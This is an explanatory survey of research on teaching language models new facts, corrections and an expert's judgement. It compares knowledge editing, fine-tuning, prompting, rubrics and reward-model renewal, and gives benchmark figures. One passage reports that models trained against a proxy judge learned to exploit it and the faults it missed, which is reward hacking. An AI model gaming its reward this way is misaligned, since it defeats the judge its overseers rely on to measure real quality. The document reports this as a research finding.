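Writing out a fact's consequences in advance works only for facts that someone has done this for. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, instead trained a model to work out the consequences when asked a question. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, showed it a few examples of useful reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

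On syllogisms, the trained model did almost as well as a model with all the documents in context. Its reasoning skill carried over to a second set of facts, where it did about as well even though it had learned those facts by fine-tuning and never practised reasoning about them. A model trained with written-out conclusions for the first set did no better on the second set than one with plain fine-tuning.

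Strict reversals, where no related fact offers another way to the answer, remained difficult. When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model listed people it had learned about and checked their descriptions, which included an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist. This can succeed because each check goes from name to description, as in training. But the model has to list the right person, and it often gets the descriptions wrong. It did far better than plain fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts, but still much worse than a model with the facts in context.

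The kettle question should be easier than the Kraken question. An assistant that reasons before answering can recall the new refund period and compare it with 20 days, if training has reliably replaced the old one.

### Following an edit to its consequences

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. For example, if the British Prime Minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" must change too. After edits with the MEMIT method, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the dependent questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of them correctly with the old facts. With ROME, another editing method, it answered 7.4% correctly, or 19.9% when it wrote out its reasoning.

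Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the new facts in a separate store. The model splits a question into steps, drafts an answer to each and checks it against the store before continuing. MeLLo did far better than the editing methods.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test called RippleEdits. For example, when a model is given the fact that someone has a new brother, the test checks whether it also updates the other siblings and leaves the mother unchanged. The paper compares ROME with putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On randomly chosen facts, a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model averaged 48.7% with ROME and 82.5% with the prompt. These scores count only edits that had worked on the direct question.

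The two methods also failed differently. When the LLaMA model had the fact in its prompt, it declined to answer in 71% of the questions it got wrong, for instance by writing "unknown", after which a customer can at least ask again. With ROME, it declined in 45% of the questions it got wrong, and more often gave a wrong name or unrelated text.

Newer editors do better, though unevenly. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 RippleEdits edits to well-known subjects. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model correctly answered 48% of questions that require a further step from the new fact, 21% of those about its logical consequences, and none of those that refer to the edited subject through another fact.

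An editing method that uses the subject's name as its key is likely to fail this way. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. A question about "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records" does not contain the name Prince, so the key that retrieves the new value may never appear at the edited layer.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, examined why fine-tuning fails at such questions. After training on a fact such as someone's new Japanese citizenship, a model named the correct country 97% to 100% of the time. But when it had to name the head of state of that person's country without reasoning first, it was right only about 30% of the time. For facts learned before fine-tuning, it answered 51% to 54% of comparable questions correctly.

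To name the head of state of "that person's country", the model has to work out the country in its middle layers, early enough to look up who leads it. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the word "Japan" near the end of its computation, which is too late for that lookup. When Shi replaced the internal state at that phrase with the one the original model has when processing text about Japan, accuracy in one model rose from 21–28% to about 55%. The model could still look up the head of state once it had the right country.

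Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, builds this into the loss by adding the term

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person]", and e is the original model's hidden state at the same layer after processing "This is about Japan". The term is zero when the two states are identical. With this term, three models answered 62% to 71% of the questions, more than they did with their own knowledge.

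Models edited with AlphaEdit answered 46% to 53% of questions correctly in the same tests, far more than *MQuAKE* found for older editors. But when a question identified the edited subject only indirectly, through another fact, they were right only 2% to 12% of the time, which is consistent with the result in *SUIT*. Shi's tests didn't let models write out their reasoning, so they probably understate how well an assistant that reasons before answering would use a new fact.

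### Comments that spread too far

A correction that reaches all its consequences can still do harm if it also affects cases it wasn't meant for. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this with 100 comments that apply only to some requests. One comment asked the model to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. A model given this comment might also leave out the explanation when answering a question about C++ or relativity.

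Their method, C3PO, turns the comment into training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request the comment could apply to, and writes requests of each kind. These are in scope ("Write a basic Queue class in Python").
2. GPT-4 also writes requests that look similar but should not change. These are near scope ("Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?").
3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset, which are out of scope ("When did the Haitian revolution begin?").
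4. The model answers all of them without the comment, then revises only its in-scope answers to follow it.

DPO trains the model to prefer each revised answer to the original. On near-scope and out-of-scope requests, the model instead learns to imitate its own original answers.

The DPO part pushes further than copying the revisions would. If π₀ is the original model and π₊ is the model revising its answer with the comment in view, the best policy is proportional to

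π₀ × (π₊ / π₀)^(1/β)

Suppose the original model gives a short answer 20% of the time and the revising model 60%. With β at 1, the training target is 60% short answers. With β at 0.5, the weights are 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 for short answers and 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2 for long ones, so the target is 90%. Because the lower β amplifies the change, examples of what to leave alone become more important.

The researchers compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the table, a higher first score means that answers follow the comment better where it applies, and a lower second score means that other answers change less.

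| Method | Follows the comment in scope | Changes other answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation with near-scope and out-of-scope requests | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope requests only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
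| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Putting the comment in the prompt had the most effect where the comment applied, but it also changed many other answers, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the comment only where relevant. Asking the model to check relevance before answering halved this spillover, but also made it ignore the comment in many cases where it did apply. C3PO followed the comment somewhat less where it applied, but had much less spillover. DPO without the protective requests had the least effect where the comment applied and the most spillover.

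The spillover scores probably include some noise, because they don't account for the direction of each change, so random differences between two answers count as spillover. GPT-4 judged most of the comments. A current model would probably judge the scope of a comment better than GPT-4 did, so the result for prompting is less discouraging now than it was in 2024.

Shi's experiments tested locality more recently, on facts instead of comments. After plain fine-tuning on a new fact, a Qwen model kept 42% of its correct answers to the same kind of question about other subjects and 83% of those to unrelated questions. LEGIBLE raised these figures to 66% and 92%. A second term in its loss keeps the model's internal states for three other subjects from changing. Without that term, LEGIBLE protected similar facts less well than an existing fine-tuning method. AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% of both kinds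 of answer after single edits, but Fang and colleagues found larger losses after thousands of edits.

Retain examples, which show what should stay the same, also limited how far corrections spread in Zheng and colleagues' prompts. Such examples do much to contain a correction, whether it goes into the context or the weights.

### The refund period and the engineers

If the company trains the assistant on the new refund period, the assistant should be able to state the period when asked. It is more likely to fail when applying it. For example, it might answer "30 days" and then refuse to refund the kettle bought 20 days ago. Adding training examples that spell out such conclusions should help, and so should letting the assistant reason before it answers. The training data also needs examples of the damage deadline, or the assistant's answers about that may change too.

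For the engineers, a trained correction is more likely to spread too far. The company has to include the user's role in every request and also add near-scope cases, especially technical questions from customers. A generator like C3PO's might miss these cases if it looks for similar topics, because the difference here is who is asking.

With examples in the prompt, the refund correction may instead spread too far. The assistant will usually handle the kettle correctly, but it may also apply 30 days to damaged goods. Loading the engineers' examples by role keeps them from affecting customers at all, but examples drawn only from code questions have less effect when an engineer asks about annual leave.

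A written rule can include its own limits, as in "Refunds are available for 30 days. The limit for reporting damage is still 14 days." This should keep the refund correction from spreading better than a notice that mentions only the refund change. The engineers' rule is riskier if it sits in everyone's prompt, because in tests by Stephan and colleagues, a comment in the prompt changed answers it shouldn't have far more than C3PO did. Even if the company loads the rule only for engineers, an engineer who asks for a full design document may get three sentences.

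A direct edit should work best when the customer uses the words "refund period". A customer who asks "Can I send back the kettle I bought three weeks ago?" doesn't use them, so the edit may have no effect and the assistant may still say 14 days. AlphaEdit's results suggest that a single edit would leave the damage deadline unchanged, but the negation tests show that even a question containing the right words can get a wrong answer. The engineers' preference has no natural subject for an edit to use as its key. An edit attached to the word "engineer" would probably miss engineers who never mention their job, and it could shorten the answer to a customer who asks when the repair engineer will arrive.

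## Which method best reproduces an expert's judgement

The company can state the refund period or the engineers' preference in a sentence, but the innovativeness reviewer may recognise an innovative proposal without being able to say fully what makes it innovative. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Advocates of training expect it to work best here, because scored examples can convey a standard that nobody has written down. Advocates of rules reply that a good list of criteria captures most of that standard.

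The most direct comparison comes from the study of nine experts and their scores for business proposals. Lin and colleagues tried to make one model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. Three of the experts were researchers in language processing and six worked in the IT industry. The researchers set aside a small number of each expert's scored proposals for training, tested the model on the others, and compared four methods:

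- With no examples, the model saw only the proposal and a description of the dimension to score.
- With few-shot prompting, it also saw a few of the expert's scores in the prompt.
- With fine-tuning, it trained a LoRA adapter on the expert's scores.
- With editing, AlphaEdit changed the weights using a few of the scores and some facts about the expert's background.

The table gives the percentage of the expert's scores that each method matched exactly, rounded to one decimal place.

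| Expert | No examples | Few-shot | Fine-tuning | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 |
| Mean | 16.1 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 29.4 |

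Fine-tuning has the highest mean, but editing did best for five of the nine experts. In those five cases, editing led the next-best method by only 0.03, 0.5, 0.7, 1.7 and 4.9 points before rounding, while fine-tuning beat it by larger margins of 11.7 points for expert B, 5.8 for C and 25.6 for D. Expert D accounts for most of the difference between the means. Without D, fine-tuning would average 31.7% and editing 30.6%.

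The tests were small, so any of editing's five leads could easily be luck. The percentages also suggest that the methods were tested on different sets of scores. Expert C's results fit 1 correct out of 43 with no examples and 10 out of 43 with editing, but 6 and 16 out of 55 for the other two methods. Editing's 29.4% in the table may also be inflated by choosing the best number of edits for each expert. When Lin and colleagues plotted editing's average accuracy against the number of edits, it peaked at 25.4%, after six edits.

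Lin and colleagues conclude that model editing suits experts whose scores are already close to the model's, and that fine-tuning can make larger changes. The results for experts B and D fit the conclusion about fine-tuning. But the model also started close to expert A, and editing made no difference for that expert, while few-shot prompting gained 8 points.

### Worse than guessing

All of these accuracies are low. *MBA* (2026), which follows the same scoring protocol, lists four or five possible scores for each dimension. If the experts used those scales, random guessing would match their scores about 24% of the time. The model without examples did worse than random guessing, and few-shot prompting did only slightly better.

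How often the edited model matched the experts' scores varied widely by dimension. Averaged over experts and numbers of edits, it matched 36.4% of scores for technical validity, 34.5% for market size and 33.4% for specificity, but only 9.9% for competitive advantage, 6.1% for the validity of the need and 4.1% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a reader can judge each dimension from the proposal's text, although judging market size also seems to need outside knowledge.

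Difficulty alone can't explain 4.1%, because a model that ignored the proposal and guessed would get at least 20%. The model must have kept giving scores that the experts rarely gave. This is a calibration error, and correcting it requires only learning which scores an expert tends to use, not understanding innovation. Some of every method's gains may come from this correction. A useful comparison would be a program that always gives the expert's most common score, but Lin and colleagues don't report one.

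The company should therefore check whether its assistant ranks proposals in the same order as the reviewer, as well as whether its scores match the reviewer's. An assistant that scores every proposal one point too high would fail the exact-match test but could still pick out the most innovative proposals.

### Did the written criteria fail?

Lin and colleagues also tried adding the experts' own explanations to the edit. Including their stated criteria lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average. Accuracy fell for seven experts, including a drop of 13.3 points for expert G, stayed the same for one and rose by 2.0 points for expert A. When the edit also included the experts' reasoning about sample proposals, the average drop was 5.1 points.

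The researchers suggest that verbal rules miss some of an expert's judgement because it is partly tacit. That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. They inserted the criteria with AlphaEdit, whose edits rely on a subject and a short answer, and an evaluation standard has neither. They never put the criteria in the prompt, where an advocate of written rules would put them, so the drop may show only that editing is a bad way to deliver instructions.

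Another problem is that the experts completed the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may be rationalisations. If an expert's standard had changed in the meantime, an accurate description of the new standard could lead a model to predict the old scores wrongly.

Editing was also sensitive to the choice of example. A single scored example raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, but the gain ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 points depending on which of ten examples the researchers chose. Swapping one example for another could therefore change accuracy more than adding the criteria did on average.

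### How well people describe their own standards

*A Lack of Insight* (Zacharakis and Meyer, 1998) provides better evidence that experts misdescribe their judgement. Venture capitalists made a series of investment decisions, then reported how much weight they had given to each piece of information. Regression on the decisions showed the weights they had actually used. The investors described their own decisions poorly, and did worse as the amount of information grew, but they decided very consistently. This favours training on decisions, since a model can learn a consistent pattern even if the expert can't describe it.

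The results for ordinary users are more mixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people who had said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from AI models. People who gave a quality higher priority favoured answers from models that other participants considered strong on that quality. They did not reliably favour answers with more of the text features meant to capture it, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. Their stated priorities were therefore related to their ratings, but a program couldn't easily turn those priorities into features of a text.

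Concrete requests were more useful than abstract priorities, but only slightly. Adding them to a model of everyone's ratings improved its predictions of individual choices by 0.13 percentage points, while adding abstract priorities did not improve them. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings. The engineers have also asked for shorter answers, so their request may be useful in the same way. The innovativeness reviewer's statement, "I value originality", is closer to an abstract priority.

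People may state their criteria badly even when good criteria exist. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, therefore used algorithms to search for the best possible written criteria. They studied 42 tasks, including predicting which papers reviewers accept and which stories readers vote for. For each task they compared two predictors, both built by training LoRA adapters on Llama 3.1 8B:

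1. One saw only how a language model had scored the text on each written criterion, along with the results of some automatic checks.
2. The other could also learn from the text itself.

Any advantage the full-text predictor has over the criteria reflects preferences that the criteria failed to capture. Spangher and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a predictor ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 50%. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the criteria reached 66.5% and the full-text predictor 79.2%. The criteria captured 16.5 of the full-text predictor's 29.2 points above chance, or 57%. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised accuracy only from 60.7% to 66.5%, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 66.8%. Removing misleading cues from the full-text predictor narrowed the gap but did not close it.

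Across whole fields, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Rules can therefore capture most of this preference in many fields, but training on examples adds something even after a thorough search for rules. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, such as weak judges and too few criteria, but stop short of calling it tacit knowledge.

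When people examined texts that the full-text predictor rated much higher than the criteria did, novelty was one of the qualities they noticed. Novelty depends on what else exists. A model trained on the whole collection has been exposed to the other texts, but a judge reading one text with a list of criteria has not. The company might therefore get better scores for innovativeness by showing the assistant earlier proposals for comparison. The gap was also larger where more people took part in a decision. The study measured only preferences that groups share, so a single reviewer's standard could be easier or harder to write down.

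### Learning from a person's choices

If the reviewer's standard is easier to show than to state, one can either put examples in the prompt or train on them. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers to choose between 100 pairs of short literary texts. A small model fine-tuned on 90 of each reader's choices predicted the rest correctly 75.8% of the time. Two larger models with five of the reader's choices in the prompt were right 55% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A written profile that a language model inferred from all 90 choices did better than the five examples but worse than fine-tuning. The readers' own survey answers about their tastes were of limited use.

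The comparison gave fine-tuning two advantages. The fine-tuned model learned from 18 times as many choices as the prompts contained, and the researchers reported its results from the stage of training with the best test accuracy. Choosing the best stage probably doesn't explain the whole gap of about 20 points, but nobody knows how the prompted models would have done with all 90 examples.

Fine-tuning also did best in a much larger experiment, though personal data contributed little. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person compared four versions of a model without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the opening answer of the version fine-tuned with their own ratings 31.8% of the time, against 28.5% for a version trained on everyone's ratings together, 22.0% for the unmodified model and 17.7% for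 a version with a description of the user in its prompt.

So most of the benefit came from training on other people's ratings. Answer length also explains part of the benefit, because the fine-tuned versions wrote longer answers and the prompted version wrote the shortest. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted version's disadvantage in people's choices was no longer statistically significant. The company could therefore train on several reviewers' scores before adapting to one reviewer. But the study used ordinary conversations, and pooling scores would help less if the company's reviewers apply different standards, as Lin and colleagues' experts seem to.

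How the expert gives judgements also matters. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate AI-written legal work at three levels of quality, which the researchers created by varying the prompts. The lawyers either scored the work against detailed written criteria or chose the better of two pieces. The ranking from their choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from their scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

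The quality of the intended order depends on the prompts that produced it, and different criteria might have worked better. Still, a reviewer who struggles to explain a score of 3 may find it easy to say which of two proposals is more innovative. The company can then train a model on these comparisons, or have a model infer rules from them and test whether the rules predict new comparisons.

### When experts disagree with themselves

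No method can perfectly match an expert's scores if the expert would not give the same scores again. Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months after the original scoring. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The researchers don't say how many scores this covers, but all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight.

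It is tempting to treat 37.5% as the highest accuracy any model could reach, but a model can agree with an expert more often than the expert agrees with themselves. Suppose the reviewer would give a certain proposal a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. Two separate scores from the reviewer would agree with a probability of

0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375

A model that always answers 3 would be right 50% of the time. More generally, if each score is drawn independently from fixed probabilities and the average self-agreement is a, the best possible accuracy lies between a and √a. For a self-agreement of 37.5%, the range is 37.5% to about 61%. Fine-tuning exceeded 37.5% for experts B and D.

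This calculation assumes that the experts' scores varied around a fixed standard. If their standards had changed, a model could in principle match every original score and still be out of date. Averaging repeated scores helps with the variation, but newer scores are needed if the standard has changed.

The experts' changes of mind also can't account for most of the failure in this study. Fine-tuning's mean of 33.3% is below even the lowest estimate of the ceiling. Changes of mind could explain many of the near misses, but not the 41.6% of the edited model's scores that were wrong by two points or more, because no expert moved a score by more than one point.

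In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out why a person's judgements vary before training on them. The person may have no real opinion, may form one on the spot from whatever stands out, or may have a stable opinion that the question fails to capture. In data on harmful requests and AI answers, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

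The recommended checks are repeating items, rewording questions and changing the order of the answers. The company could start by slipping 30 old proposals into the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer ranks them in much the same order as before, the assistant has a standard to learn, even if the exact scores have changed. If the order has changed too, more training on the old scores will mostly teach the assistant noise.

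## How much feedback and computing each method needs

Rescoring 30 old proposals at ten minutes each takes the innovativeness reviewer five hours, and most training methods need far more feedback than that. Advocates of prompts, rules and edits say their methods need less feedback and computing, and GEPA did need far fewer attempts than GRPO. Whether such methods are worthwhile depends on how much of the possible improvement they deliver. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured this for work that an expert can judge well but only in small amounts.

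### Renewing a reward model with scarce feedback

Ye and Benton use the expert to correct a cheaper judge, the proxy, which then scores the thousands of answers that reinforcement learning needs. The proxy is a copy of the model in training, prompted to critique an answer and score it from 0 to 100. Training against it works for a while and then over-optimises, so the expert has to correct the proxy again. In the version that corrects it by prompt, the loop runs as follows:

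1. The current model writes fresh answers, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. A language model turns a few of these critiques into a new grading prompt for the proxy. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the researchers keep the three prompts whose scores agree best with the expert's on other answers.
3. GRPO trains the model for 50 steps on the proxy's scores.
4. The expert scores 100 new answers. If the scores have held up, training continues from step 3. If they have clearly fallen, the loop returns to step 1.

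The other version fine-tunes the proxy on the expert's critiques every few hundred steps. Both versions change the weights of the model that writes the answers, so the prompt version is not training-free. They differ only in how they correct the proxy that judges those answers.

The researchers tried two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in a proposed alignment research project. In each task, a stronger model stood in for a human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

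To find out how much improvement was possible, they also trained each model directly on the stand-in expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then reported each cheaper method's result as the share of that improvement it achieved, which they call the performance gap recovered:

(score after the method − original score) / (score after direct training − original score)

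A method that recovers 35% of the gap therefore raises the score by about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans. When direct training ran too long, the models' answers became nearly all the same, so the researchers stopped it by hand before that point. Recovering 100% of the gap means matching the score at which they stopped, which may not be the highest possible.

| Method | Short stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
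|---|---|---|
| Proxy with a plain grading prompt, never corrected | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy corrected by rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy corrected by fine-tuning, less feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy corrected by fine-tuning, more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Prompt optimisation, no training of the model | 0% | 25% |

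### What correcting the judge by prompt achieved

A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. The stand-in expert wrote each rubric after comparing its own critiques of ten answers with the proxy's. On the stories, using these rubrics recovered about four times as much of the gap as the plain grading prompt. Nearly all of the gain came from the first rubric. Under later rubrics, almost every story soon scored high, and the researchers suspect that the proxy's judgement becomes harder to adjust by prompting once a model has trained against it.

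On the research plans, rubrics did no better than the plain grading prompt. The difference between 35% and 39% is under one point on the 100-point scale, so it is better treated as a tie than as evidence that rubrics hurt. Haiku 4.5 was already a decent judge of these plans, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading instructions. If so, rubrics will matter less as models improve, at least for standards that the model already knows, which would not include a company's private ones.

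Few-shot prompts, which showed the proxy five complete expert critiques, were largely ineffective on both tasks. The proxy's judgments could match the expert's well at the start, but the model learned to exploit these prompts faster than it exploited rubrics. Giving the proxy separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap, using around 5,000 expert samples, but the same approach did not help with the research plans.

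GEPA-style prompt optimisation used the expert's critiques to rewrite the task instructions, without changing the model's weights. It did not improve the stories, even with hundreds to thousands of expert samples. GEPA's original results were much better, but they were on very different tasks. A prompt can instruct a model to search for a missing link, but a small model instructed to avoid clichés may be unable to do so.

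The rubrics also needed more feedback than their length suggests. Writing one took ten critiques, but choosing among 20 candidates took 800 expert scores, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. The total for the stories was about 3,000. The researchers tried picking more informative answers for the expert to critique, either those on which the proxy's scores varied or those on which it disagreed with the expert, but neither method helped.

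### What fine-tuning the judge achieved

Fine-tuning the proxy on a small number of critiques made its scores agree less with the expert's than before, and it took thousands of critiques to make them agree more. For the stories, the setting with the least feedback used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 at each renewal, and recovered about 80% of the gap. A setting with three times as much feedback recovered no more, which the researchers attribute to instability late in training. The setting with the most feedback used 20,000 critiques at the start and 10,000 at each renewal, and recovered the whole gap.

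Renewing the proxy was necessary. When the researchers started again from the original model, training with a proxy based only on that model's answers could not achieve the full improvement, but training with proxies from the second and third rounds could. The data for those later proxies included better stories, among them the kinds that the earlier proxy had scored too highly.

The written critiques mattered as much as the number of samples. A proxy trained only to predict the expert's scores over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as the heaviest setting used. With the same amount of feedback, a proxy trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. This is stronger evidence for collecting comments than most of the earlier experiments, because the scores and critiques came from the same expert and described the same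 stories. The innovativeness reviewer could therefore skip the scores and write only comments.

The comments in this experiment were long, methodical and written by a frontier model, so fine-tuning on them may have taught the proxy some of that model's general skill as a critic as well as its taste. A busy reviewer's two-line notes would teach the proxy less. The study also covers only two tasks, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice, though they say the differences between methods were larger than those between runs.

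"Fewer samples" is also relative to an enormous number. If 3,000 samples is 50 times fewer than direct training used, direct training used about 150,000, and the other ratios for the stories work out at roughly 7,500 and 50,000. At ten minutes each, a human reviewer would need:

| Method for the stories | Critiques or scores | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, 35% of the gap | 3,000 | 500 hours |
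| Fine-tuning, 80% | 7,500 | 1,250 hours |
| Fine-tuning, 100% | 50,000 | 8,300 hours |

Even the recipe in the first row takes about three months of full-time work. A company with one reviewer can't follow any of these recipes unchanged, but it could use the least demanding part, a plain grading prompt with occasional checks by the reviewer to decide when to stop.

### Rubrics from 70 comparisons

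Other researchers report that rubrics need far less feedback. In the usual form, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, each criterion has a weight. A judge model decides how far an answer meets each criterion, and the reward combines these judgements:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Here sⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j, 0 if it doesn't, or a value in between if the judge gives partial credit. Suppose a rubric for innovativeness gives a weight of 3 to "solves the problem in a way that existing products do not", 2 to "combines ideas from different fields" and 1 to "explains why nobody has done this before". A proposal that meets only the first and last earns 4 out of 6, and anyone can see that it lost the other two points on the second criterion.

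Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, learned such criteria from 70 comparisons. For each pair of answers, a model wrote criteria that might explain the preference, tested whether a judge using them would choose the preferred answer, and revised them if not. An algorithm then kept a small set of criteria that differed from one another as much as possible. With these criteria, Qwen3-8B picked the better answer 80.9% of the time on RewardBench2, a test for reward models. A reward model built from Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%.

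The reported 370,000-fold saving in data leaves out the large amount of data used in Qwen3-8B's earlier training. The model already scored 74.4% without any of the 70 comparisons, and the rubric raised its score by only 6.5 points. The rubric mostly directs abilities that the model gained from that earlier training.

The test also uses fixed answers that weren't written to score well with the judge, whereas the models in Ye and Benton's experiments soon learned which faults the proxy missed. A rubric from 70 comparisons may therefore be useful for ranking proposals that people have written, but much less useful as a training target.

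Revising the rubric during training is a partial remedy. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria as training goes on, comparing pairs of answers to find faults or good qualities that the existing rubric misses. This beat training on fixed human-written rubrics by up to 8 percentage points. In the story experiment, new rubrics stopped helping after the first, so the benefit evidently depends on the task or how the rubric is revised.

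### Trading computing for feedback

A model can also learn as much from fewer comparisons than ordinary training uses. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight Gemma model on fewer than 20,000 choices between answers and matched the performance of offline training on 200,000.

The algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, so the next answers come from a slightly better model. It also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses this to decide which two answers to show. A small constant added to every reinforcement signal prevents the sudden collapse that had ended earlier online runs. The paper projects a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices by extrapolating well beyond its data.

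As with the stories, the feedback came from a model instead of people, in this case a large reward model trained on real human choices. Choosing what to ask helped here but made no difference to Ye and Benton's grading prompts. This is probably because a prompt holds only five or ten critiques, so choosing better ones can have little effect, while Asghari and colleagues made thousands of choices and kept all the results in the weights.

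These methods save feedback by using more computing. The basic online version of the algorithm generates 32 answers for every choice it collects, while simply logging a comparison takes two. In Ye and Benton's method, the model trains for 50 steps between expert checks. During those steps it writes 3,200 stories, and the proxy grades each one six times, for a total of 19,200 gradings.

### Training on seven demonstrations

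Training can make sense with only a handful of examples, though many people assume it takes hundreds or thousands and that a smaller set belongs in a prompt. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam et al., 2024) introduced DITTO, which trains a model on fewer than ten samples of what a person wants.

DITTO gets more out of each sample by assuming that the person's own text is better than anything the model writes. It first fine-tunes the model briefly on the samples. The model then writes several answers to each request that the samples respond to, and each answer becomes the rejected one in a pair with the person's text. DITTO trains the model on these pairs with DPO, has the improved model write new answers, and repeats the process. Some pairs also rank answers from later versions of the model above those from earlier versions. With seven samples and ten answers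 per request in each of four rounds, DITTO has 280 rejected answers.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B to imitate each of 20 authors, using seven texts per author. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. The table shows how often each method won its comparisons with the others.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, seven texts in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
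| GPT-4, seven texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Even ordinary fine-tuning on seven texts beat putting the same texts in Mistral's prompt. In a separate study, 16 people each gave four samples of how they wanted emails written, then chose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and ordinary fine-tuning won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the samples in its prompt and 46.9% with a prompt the participant had written and refined. Many participants were doctoral students used to writing prompts, so lack of practice doesn't explain the 46.9%.

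Zhao and colleagues found nearly the opposite for Llama-3.1-8B, where prompting did better when there were few examples. But they tested the general helpfulness of a base model, while Shaikh and colleagues tested how closely a model that already had a strong style matched one writer. Examples in the prompt did not remove that style, and the outputs still contained phrases such as "hope this message finds you well".

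Two years of progress have probably weakened DITTO's advantage, because current models follow examples much better than Mistral 7B and that version of GPT-4 did. The experiment also concerned style, which every sentence of a sample demonstrates. Seven scored proposals contain only seven scores, far fewer than the hundreds of small choices about tone in seven emails. So the result applies more directly to the engineers' preference for short answers than to the reviewer's judgement. It does rule out the general claim that training needs a large dataset.

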